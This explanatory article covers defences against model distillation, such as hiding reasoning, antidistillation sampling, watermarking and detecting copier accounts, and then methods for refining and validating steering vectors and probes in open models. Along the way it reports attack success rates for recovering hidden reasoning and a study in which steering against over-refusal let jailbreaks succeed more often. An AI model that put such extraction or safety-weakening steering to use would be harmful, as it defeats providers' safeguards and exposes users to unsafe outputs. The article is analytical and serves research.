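Providers can hide a model's reasoning and show only a summary, as Anthropic does. OpenAI has strengthened the protection of its models' reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, six attacking models tried to recover protected reasoning and adapted to the system's responses. For reasoning from an earlier request, the attacks worked 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI improved its safeguards, and 0.2% of the time on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, OKDIARIO reports that the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. New kinds of attack might do better. Even if the reasoning stayed completely hidden, copiers could still train on the summaries and answers, and OpenAI's student model learned a good deal from those.

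A more aggressive option is to alter the visible text so that students learn less from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes how the teacher picks its words, and compares the result with ordinary sampling at settings where the teacher is equally accurate on maths problems. In a talk on the paper, Zico Kolter said that with teacher accuracy at 80%, students trained on ordinary traces solved 62% of problems, and students trained on altered traces solved about 45%. The altered traces were mostly reasonable but contained oddities, such as fragments of code in a problem about schoolchildren's pocket money. Kolter expected that a determined copier could filter these out.

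Customers would see the oddities too. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory therefore recommends altering responses subtly, and only for suspected distillers. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling would then get worse answers without knowing it. The advisory also says that Chinese companies already check the quality of the responses they receive to detect such countermeasures.

Providers must identify copiers before they can target alterations at them. Krishna and colleagues built a classifier that recognised about 99% of their nonsense queries, but modern campaigns send prompts that look like ordinary work. Anthropic gives the example of a request for a data analyst's insights, which is harmless on its own and suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Providers therefore have to look for patterns across accounts. One network of resellers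 ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. OpenAI says it now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

A provider can watermark its model's answers without having to recognise the copier. In an experiment on judging whether one sentence follows from another, Krishna and colleagues did this by returning wrong answers to 0.1% of queries. The surrogate repeated 52.8% of the wrong answers after three passes through the data and 87.2% after ten. A surrogate trained without the watermark gave the same wrong answers to 2.8% of those queries, and was more accurate on the real task by a point or less. A copier who expects watermarks can weaken them, for example by extracting a second surrogate from the first with different queries.

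No defence at the API can stop a copier who never queries the API. Developers have bought logs of other people's conversations with American models, as Tom's Hardware reports, and those conversations came from legitimate accounts. Gudibande and colleagues similarly got most of their ChatGPT text from conversations that users had posted publicly online.

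## How is the same loop used to refine vectors inside an open model?

Anyone who runs an open model can read every number inside it, but may still not know how it represents a property such as formality. Researchers usually look for this in the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that its layers compute while processing an input. Their working assumption is that a property like formality corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. A linear probe uses that direction to detect the property. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations to change what the model writes.

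### Directions from contrasting examples

Both methods start with examples that have the property and examples that lack it, such as formal and casual messages. The researcher runs each one through the model and records the activation h at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over the text. With n₁ formal and n₀ casual examples, the difference of means is

d = (1/n₁) · Σ h_formal − (1/n₀) · Σ h_casual

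A logistic probe uses the same formula as the logistic regression models that Tramèr and colleagues extracted, with the activation as its input:

Pr[formal] = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, and the weights w then serve as the direction. To steer, the researcher replaces h with

h + α · d / |d|

at each token, where α sets the strength. A negative α makes the text more casual.

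Neither the difference of means nor the logistic probe is clearly better for steering. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 11 tasks, including positive sentiment and elaborate vocabulary. The difference of means did better on two models and the probe on two others. The gap was under 3 percentage points except on the smallest model, where the probe led by about 8.

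The choice of examples probably matters more, because the difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the two groups. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates formality with a request for a professional email about quarterly performance and a request to text a friend about the same quarter. The audience changes along with the tone, and the length most likely does too. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reduces this problem by matching its pairs for length, topic and sentence structure. The source of the text can matter too. According to *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), machine-written text seems to have its own direction, which was similar across 16 data sets. If people wrote the formal examples and a model wrote the casual ones, the vector would probably contain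 some of that direction.

Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't solve this. In preliminary experiments for *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), the direction of the steering vector stopped changing after about 100 pairs, which shows that the estimate was stable but not that it was correct.

### The analogy with extraction

One way to improve a poor direction is to collect different examples, and the retraining loop offers a way to do it.

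| Extraction | Refining a vector |
|---|---|
| Target model | Ideal direction for the property |
| Surrogate | Current probe or steering vector |
| Query | A text that the model writes, often under the current steering vector |
| Target's answer | Annotator's judgement of the text |
| Retraining | New difference of means or new probe from all labelled activations |

The annotator can be a person or another language model. In each round, the researcher samples texts, has the annotator label them, records their activations and recalculates the direction. As in DAgger, the current estimate influences which texts get sampled. The researcher could also ask for labels on texts near the probe's boundary, as in adaptive retraining. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking*, an ICML 2026 study of the robustness of safety training, explicitly treats the search for steering vectors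 as model extraction.

### An example with tone and length

Suppose activations have only two axes, one for tone and one for text length. The second axis is realistic, since *How Much is Left?* (2026) finds that language models linearly encode how much of their output is still to come. The first examples are long formal emails, with an average activation of (1, 1), and short casual messages, with an average of (−1, −1). The difference between the averages is (2, 2), which points halfway between the two axes and has a cosine of 0.71 with the tone axis. Steering with this vector would make texts longer as well as more formal.

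The researcher now adds a batch of the same size in which length doesn't vary with tone, so the formal texts average (1, 0) and the casual ones (−1, 0). The averages over both batches are (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), and their difference is (2, 1).

| Batches added | Difference of means | Cosine with tone axis | Angle to tone axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | 0.71 | 45° |
| 1 | (2, 1) | 0.89 | 27° |
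| 2 | (2, 0.67) | 0.95 | 18° |
| 3 | (2, 0.5) | 0.97 | 14° |
| 9 | (2, 0.2) | 0.995 | 6° |

After k batches the cosine is

1 / √(1 + 1/(k+1)²)

The first batch helps most, and the original examples always keep some influence. Discarding them would give the right direction immediately in this example, but in practice a single batch may be small and noisy.

The result depends on where the new batches come from. Suppose the researcher steers with the first vector in both directions and has the results labelled. Steering one way gives long formal texts and the other way gives short casual ones, so the difference stays at (2, 2) however often the loop runs. It would be better to sample many texts at the same steering strength, or to request short formal texts and long casual ones directly.

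A logistic probe can sometimes correct part of the error without new data. If tone and length vary independently within each group, and the variation is normally distributed and the same in both groups, the best weights are each axis's difference of means divided by its variance. With a variance of 1 for tone and 4 for length, the original examples give weights of (2, 0.5), which have a cosine of 0.97 with the tone axis. The probe gives length less weight because length is a less reliable sign of a text's group.

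### Self-improving steering

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Model Steering*, apply the loop to the general quality of a model's answers. Each round of their method, SIMS, works as follows:

1. The model, steered by the latest version of the steering function, writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A judge compares the answers. The preferred ones become positive examples and the others negative examples.
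3. The original model processes both sets, and the researcher records its activations.
4. An existing steering method learns a new steering function from these activations, which replaces the old one.

In the experiments, that function rotated the activations instead of adding a fixed vector. Unlike DAgger, the basic version trains only on the latest round's answers, although one variant stores earlier ones and picks those with the clearest contrast.

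The table shows results for Llama 3 8B with answers limited to 128 tokens. The win rate is the average probability that GPT-4o, as judge, prefers the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's. Such judges can be biased by length, so the adjusted figure is a statistical estimate of what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

| Version | Adjusted win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.86% | 3.35% |
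| Steering learned from human-ranked answers | 18.36% | 5.12% |
| SIMS, round 1 | 11.89% | 4.00% |
| SIMS, round 2 | 13.16% | 4.31% |
| SIMS, round 3 | 20.06% | 5.93% |
| SIMS, round 5 | 20.12% | 5.83% |

SIMS overtook steering from human rankings in the third round and then levelled off. But the raw win rate rose by less than 3 points, so most of the reported gain appears only after adjusting for length. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, which is closer to normal use, SIMS raised the length-adjusted win rate from 20.63% to 26.35% and the raw rate from 21.80% to 23.69%.

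By default, SIMS uses PairRM, a separate model built to rank answers, as its judge, although Zhu and colleagues describe the method as working without external supervision. That description better fits a variant in which the steered model's own base model ranks the answers. This variant did about as well, with a best adjusted rate of 20.42%. The adjusted rate still rose to 6.03% when the researchers assigned answers to the positive and negative sets at random, so some of the improvement did not depend on judgements.

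The loop also needs a model that sometimes does what the researcher wants. A model with 1 billion parameters reached an adjusted rate of only 0.92%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its short, repetitive answers, which left the judge little to choose between.

### Persona vectors

Researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. Their method needs only a written description of a character trait to extract a vector for it, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Neural Transparency* (2025) used the method to find a vector for empathy in a small Llama model. Another language model wrote five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for empathy and the other for its opposite. The Llama model then produced 400 responses to test questions under these prompts. The data included responses to the empathetic prompts only if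 they were rated above 50, and responses to the opposite prompts only if they were rated below 50. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two groups.

The ratings are used to remove responses in which the model did not follow its instructions. *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires a coherence score of at least 50 from a judge, so that garbled text does not affect the vector. The procedure is easy to repeat for many traits, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240, such as "dramatic" and "speculative".

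A persona vector comes from a single round of sampling and labelling. The responses in that round all come from a model that has just read an instruction to behave in a certain way, so the vector may partly represent having received that instruction. Continuing the loop could correct this likely flaw. One would steer the model with the vector, have the judge rate the new responses, and recalculate the vector from them.

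### The model's own outputs and borrowed text

Sampling from the model takes more work than using existing text, but there is some evidence that it gives better probes. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes to detect hallucinations (details that a model makes up) in three text-generation tasks. Some examples contained the model's own mistakes, and others contained mistakes that people had inserted into correct texts. Probes tested on the same kind of data they had trained on beat a human expert at recognising responses that contained hallucinations, but probes trained on the inserted mistakes were poor at detecting the model's own. A good score on existing text is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on the model's own output.

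*How Much is Left?* found a similar asymmetry for probes that predict how many tokens a model has left to write. Probes trained on natural-language data sets beat a simple baseline in 10 of 18 tests on synthetic tasks, such as counting, but probes trained on synthetic tasks beat it in none of 22 tests on natural language. This comparison is about how narrow the training data was, not who wrote it.

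*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) suggests a possible reason why a model's own text is more useful. Its oracles are language models trained to interpret another model's activations, partly by predicting the text that comes next. With web pages, the preceding text may be enough to predict what follows, so the oracle can ignore much of what the activations contain. Replacing web pages with the model's own reasoning raised the oracles' score from 0.244 to 0.274, where 0 is guessing. The gain is modest, and oracles are far more complex than linear probes.

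Borrowed or artificial examples can help in the first round, when examples of a rare behaviour are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that adding positive examples generated by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, although adding too many made the probes worse. With only 1 to 10 positive examples, probes also did better on average when trained with many negative examples than with an equal number. A later version, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), includes both borrowed emails and a model's own answers, but for different tasks and models, so it can't show which source is better.

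### Where the analogy breaks down

Ordinary extraction copies a target that exists, even if the copier can't see inside it, but there may be no ideal direction for a steering vector to match. *Curveball Steering* (2026) argues in its title that the right direction to steer "isn't always linear". What is treated as one property may also turn out to be several. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for risk-taking and tested them on four open models. The models played a card-turning game and a balloon-inflating game, and answered two personality questionnaires. The researchers counted an effect only if it was clearly larger than that of random directions.

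| Source of the vector | Changed behaviour in the games | Changed questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of personality traits | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| Model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

The vectors that changed behaviour were almost at right angles to those that changed the questionnaire answers. Instructions seemed to work on both, but kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour after the researchers removed surface cues, such as a general preference for larger quantities. A vector built from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other game. "Risk-taking" therefore has no single ideal direction in these models. Sampling the model's own text did not solve the problem either, because one of the trait methods, a persona vector,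 was already built that way.

Even if a good direction exists, it need not be unique. Adding a component that has no effect on the output gives a different vector with the same behaviour, much as a dead unit can have any weights without changing a network's function. Very different directions can also work fairly well. When Hsu and colleagues trained a formula to adjust the steering strength at every token, random directions in Llama 3.1 8B averaged 63.1% across the 11 tasks, against 83.6% for directions learned from examples.

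The annotator also judges the behaviour, not the vector. An annotator can be wrong about whether a text is formal, whereas a target's answer is correct by definition because the copier wants to reproduce the target. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that a judge model had credited outputs only weakly related to the concept, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) warns that judges may systematically prefer certain ways of expressing a trait. Suppose the annotator in the tone example tends to mistake length for formality, so that the new texts labelled formal average (1, 0.5) and those labelled casual average (−1, −0.5). The cosine with the tone axis then approaches 0.89 and never exceeds it, however many batches the researcher adds.

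Finally, the samples depend on the current estimate, because changing the steering vector changes the texts the model writes. Two runs of the loop can therefore collect different data and settle on different vectors. In model extraction, by contrast, the target's answer to an input doesn't depend on the copier's surrogate. If the model never writes a short formal text, the annotator can't label one. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) avoids this problem by using answers that people have corrected. It adjusts steering vectors for an image-description model to make the corrected answers more probable, and adds a penalty that keeps each vector close to its starting point.

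Sometimes the loop has a real target. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses steering to imitate the effect of a written instruction, so the target is the same model with that instruction in its prompt. The researcher can query this prompted model on any input and compare its outputs and activations directly with those of the steered model. Because success means behaving like the prompted model, the vector is also meant to copy any faults in how that model follows the instruction.

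### Refining a vector without new examples

Researchers can try to remove the unwanted parts of a vector instead of collecting more examples. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of features. Each feature has its own direction, and only a few of the many thousands are active at a time. Researchers describe a feature in words based on the texts that activate it. In the tone example, the vector (2, 2) might consist of a feature for formal language and another for long texts. Subtracting the second would leave (2, 0), which is the right direction.

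Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement*, start with the difference of means from 50 pairs and find the features that are more active in the positive examples. GPT-4o-mini reads each feature's description and decides whether it is relevant to the behaviour. The method then searches the other features for descriptions similar to the relevant ones, since 50 pairs may not activate everything that matters. The refined vector is

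v_refined = α₁ · v − α₂ · v_noise + α₃ · v_useful

where v_noise combines the irrelevant features and v_useful the newly found ones.

They tested this on five behaviours, including a preference for quick rewards. For that preference, the relevant features included urgency and limited time, while the irrelevant ones included numbers and expressions of gratitude. On average, 104 of about 112 features in the original vector were irrelevant. Removing them raised the average success rate from 45.6% to 49.2%, adding the missing features raised it to 52.8%, and doing both raised it to 56.4%.

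The gain of almost 11 points corresponds to 27 of the 250 test answers. GPT-4o-mini both selected the features and judged the answers, so if it misidentifies a behaviour, the error could affect both steps. Wang and colleagues also tuned the three strengths and the number of added features separately for each behaviour. For one behaviour they published results for a range of settings, and the refined vector did no better than the original when all three strengths were equal.

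The method needs no new labelled texts, but it still depends on someone's judgement of the features and on descriptions that may be wrong. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) splits steering vectors into basis vectors and tests each one by steering the model with it separately. A judge then compares the steered responses with unsteered ones to work out what each basis vector does. This again requires new texts, but the judge labels a handful of directions instead of sorting every text into a positive or negative group.

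## How can one tell whether a refined vector is the right one?

A refined vector can stop changing without being correct. A researcher could make three claims about a formality vector, each of which needs its own evidence: that it predicts which texts the annotator will label formal, that adding it makes the model write more formally, and that it represents only formality.

### Same labels, different effects

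Suppose activations have three axes, for tone, greetings and length. The formal examples are all at (1, 1, 1) and the casual ones at (−1, −1, −1), because every formal text was long and opened with a greeting, while every casual text was short and had no greeting. Later layers make the output more formal by 2 for each unit of tone and longer by 3 for each unit of length. The greeting axis has no effect on the output. A direction classifies a text as formal if its dot product with the text's activation is positive.

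| Direction | Examples classified correctly | Change in formality when added | Change in length when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | All | +2 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 0) | All | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | All | +2 | +3 |
| (1, 5, 0) | All | +2 | 0 |

The direction (0, 1, 0) is a perfect probe on these examples but useless for steering. The direction (1, 0, 1) works for steering but has a side effect. The direction (1, 5, 0) has exactly the same effect on the output as the tone axis, although the angle between them is 79°. As a probe, it relies mostly on greetings, so it would misclassify a long formal text with no greeting, which is at (1, −1, 1).

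*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) shows that good detection does not guarantee good steering in real models either. The benchmark used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma models, with 144 generated training texts per concept, half of them containing it. The detection test included difficult negatives that used a related word in another sense. For steering, a judge model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

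The difference of means was among the best methods for detection. The steering scores below are for layer 20 and come from *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025), which used the same benchmark.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
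| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| HyperSteer, one vector per concept | 0.512 | 0.751 |
| HyperSteer, vector adapted to each prompt | 0.742 | 1.091 |

ReFT-r1 also produces a single vector per concept, but trains it both to detect the concept and to make the positive texts more probable. It scored two to three times as high as the difference of means. HyperSteer uses a second language model to generate vectors from a description of the concept. HyperSteer did much better when it also received the steered model's activations on the current prompt, which suggests that the most effective vector for a concept can vary between prompts.

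Part of the gap between methods may come from how researchers choose directions. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA on this benchmark if researchers select and label the features with supervision. Features selected only for interpretability were also surprisingly good at causing what their labels described. How well a feature detects a concept can therefore help predict whether steering with it will produce that concept, but one still has to test the effect.

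### Why more rounds may not help

Collecting more labels can correct some kinds of annotator mistakes but not others. Suppose a researcher collects 100 texts, 25 of each kind in the table below, so that length no longer varies with tone. Two annotators each label 80 of the texts correctly. One makes mistakes at random, and the other tends to mistake length for formality.

| Texts | Labelled formal by careless annotator | Labelled formal by length-biased annotator |
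|---|---|---|
| 25 long formal | 20 | 25 |
| 25 short formal | 20 | 15 |
| 25 long casual | 5 | 10 |
| 25 short casual | 5 | 0 |
| Difference of means (tone, length) | (1.2, 0) | (1.2, 0.8) |
| Cosine with tone axis | 1 | 0.83 |

With perfect labels, the difference would be (2, 0). Careless mistakes make the vector shorter but leave its direction unchanged, and more data would average out any chance deviation. The length bias turns the vector by 34°, and more data doesn't correct that. If the same annotator then judges the steered texts, the vector will seem to work very well, because it makes texts longer and the annotator mistakes longer texts for more formal ones.

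The loop may also miss a second direction, because the current vector influences which texts the model writes. For example, a model might have one direction for the formality of letters and another for the formality of contracts. If the researcher samples only letters, the contract direction hardly varies and can't appear in the difference of means.

### Is there a unique right vector?

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that behaviour can't determine a steering vector. If J is the table of derivatives showing how each logit changes with each activation, adding αv to an activation h gives

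logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + α · J · v

If J · v₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ change the logits equally. Such a v₀ exists whenever the rank of J is below the number of activation dimensions, and v can then have infinitely many equivalents, as (1, 5, 0) was to (1, 0, 0). The proof holds only for this linear approximation. It also assumes that the model is differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out the trait, and that steering has some effect. J changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another. The two vectors are fully equivalent only if every prompt's J sends v₀ to zero, and the proof doesn't show that such a v₀ exists.

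The paper tested the idea on five traits in two models by adding random directions at right angles to the steering vector. This made little difference to the scores that classifiers gave the outputs for each trait. The average effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between two means in standard deviations) was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, both below 0.2 and so considered negligible. In a further test with different kinds of prompts, the effect size reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which the paper attributes to noisy classifiers.

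The logits, however, changed a lot. For formality in Qwen, steering moved them by 43.7, and adding a perpendicular direction of the same length moved them by another 40.9. If that direction had been in the null space, the second number would have been close to zero. The paper points out that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits further, by 57.8. But replacing the vector removes one effect and adds another, so if the two effects are unrelated, we would expect a distance of about √(43.7² + 40.9²) = 59.9. The experiment therefore shows that many vectors can get the same score for a trait, not that they have the same effect on the model.

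*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) gives a positive result. Its method takes the differences between the activations of paired texts and searches for a set of concept directions that explains each difference using as few of them as possible. Suppose some pairs differ only in tone, by (1, 0), and others only in length, by (0, 1). If the directions are the two axes, each difference needs only one. The alternatives (1, 1) and (1, −1) would both be needed for every difference, so the method rejects them.

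Joshi and colleagues prove that this recovers every concept's direction, except for order and scale, under four assumptions:

1. Activations are a linear function of the concepts.
2. The directions of the concepts that vary within pairs are linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than activation dimensions.
3. The changes are varied enough to span all of these concepts.
4. No two concepts always change together, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

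The fourth assumption fails for the examples at the start of this section, where every formal text was also long. Researchers can do more about this assumption than about the others, by collecting pairs in which tone changes but length doesn't. The theorem doesn't cover concepts that never vary within a pair.

The two results are compatible because they are based on different evidence. Many vectors may fit the outputs equally well even when the activations, together with these assumptions, are enough to identify only one. The theorem does not guarantee that this vector's direction is the best for steering.

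Joshi and colleagues measured how well the directions recovered from Gemma-2-2B correlated with labelled concepts. On simple texts with two correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90, compared with 0.58 for the best ordinary sparse autoencoder and 0.77 for a linear probe that had the labels. On a data set about refusing requests, their method scored 0.62, barely above the ordinary autoencoder's 0.61 and well below the probe's 0.90. Its advantage over ordinary autoencoders may have shrunk because real texts fit the assumptions less well.

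Some concepts may need several dimensions. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) proves for a simple linear model that data from many tasks can determine a concept's subspace but not the axes within it. If that subspace is a plane, two runs could return perpendicular vectors in it and both be right, so comparing the planes is more informative than comparing the vectors.

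### Reliability and side effects

An average effect can hide failures. If steering strengthens a trait by 3 on half of the inputs and weakens it by 1 on the other half, the average of +1 looks like success. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, checked for this in two older chat models on 40 multiple-choice data sets. They steered each input at seven strengths and measured how the model's preference for the answer with the trait changed. On several data sets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

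They traced part of this variation to the answer format. Although the trait appeared equally often under options A and B in the training data, on some data sets it was easier to steer the model towards the trait when it was option A, and on others when it was option B. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually also worked when the researchers added instructions for or against the trait, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But they transferred less well to prompts on which the unsteered model behaved differently from how it did on the original ones. This is a problem because people often steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

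In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé examined the side effects of steering four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a prop knife for a play. The training examples also included refusals of harmful requests, so that the vectors would preserve those refusals. The table gives scores before and after steering with the difference of means. A jailbreak is text added to a request to get past a model's safety training.

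| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with a jailbreak added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

General knowledge, arithmetic and fluency mostly stayed the same, and so did refusals of plainly worded harmful requests. Safety under jailbreaks fell for all five steering methods on all four models, by 0.05 to 0.30. Goyal and Daumé found that a jailbreak moves a harmful request's activations towards those of harmless requests, so a vector that encourages the model to answer harmless requests also encourages it to answer jailbroken ones. They studied only one behaviour, but a researcher who tested only prompts without jailbreaks would have judged most of these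 vectors safe.

### The tests a careful study would run

- **New prompts from another distribution.** A formality vector built from emails should also work on stories and dialogue. The researcher should report the share of inputs that move the wrong way as well as the average.
- **A second, independent annotator.** This person or model should not have labelled the training texts or know which texts were steered. Two language models may both favour long answers, so it helps to compare texts of equal length.
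- **Random directions of equal size.** They show how much of the effect any disturbance would have produced. A vector calculated from shuffled labels is a stricter control, because it comes from the same texts.
- **Agreement between separate runs.** The runs should start from different examples and use different samples. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so even 0.3 is far above chance while leaving the vectors mostly different.
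- **Side effects.** Besides general ability, the researcher should test behaviour closely related to the target, on both ordinary and unusual prompts.

High agreement is fairly easy to get within one data set. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that vectors from 100 samples had a cosine above 0.9 with a vector from 500 samples on most of 36 data sets. Each set of 100 was drawn from the same 500, which raises the figure. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) found average correlations above 0.86 between vectors from different word pairs that expressed the same change, such as singular to plural. Neither result rules out an error that all the examples share.

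Published refinement methods pass only some of these tests. Zhu and colleagues had a separate judge and a random-label control, but their win rates measure general answer quality, not whether separate runs agree or related behaviour changed. Wang and colleagues had no independent annotator, tested their method on only one model, and reported success rates for the target behaviours but not side effects. Joshi and colleagues repeated their training runs and tested transfer. A vector for changing English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects. They acknowledge that their method still needs testing on harder tasks and more complex texts.

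Researchers test for side effects least often. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks and counted eight that checked fluency or general performance, two that checked closely related behaviour, and none that checked whether that behaviour persisted when the prompts changed. They give HyperSteer slightly too little credit, since its score includes fluency.

### Does the vector need to be unique?

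Defenders of steering can reply that a vector need not be unique to be useful. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* itself describes the limitation as "representational, not functional". Someone who wants to flag formal emails needs a vector that predicts formality in the emails they receive, while someone who wants formal answers needs one that produces them without unacceptable side effects. If several vectors meet the need equally well, either person can use any of them.

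This reply works only if "equally well" covers the inputs the model will receive in use. The directions (1, 0, 0) and (1, 5, 0) are equally good probes until the inputs include a formal email without a greeting.

Other uses depend on what the vector represents. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, use steering to look for bias in four simulated decisions, including credit scoring and college admissions. To test for gender bias, for example, they remove explicit mentions of gender from an applicant's profile, shift the model's activations along a gender vector, and see whether the decision changes. This often indicated substantial bias where changing words in the profile had shown little.

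Cyberey and colleagues' gender vector deliberately includes indirect associations, such as stereotyped occupations. If steering with it also changed how the model represents an applicant's actual job, the credit decision might change for that reason, and the audit would wrongly report gender bias. The researchers therefore checked other variables relevant to the decision and report that steering had little effect on them. More than one gender vector could work for such an audit, provided that steering with it doesn't change how the model represents income and occupation.
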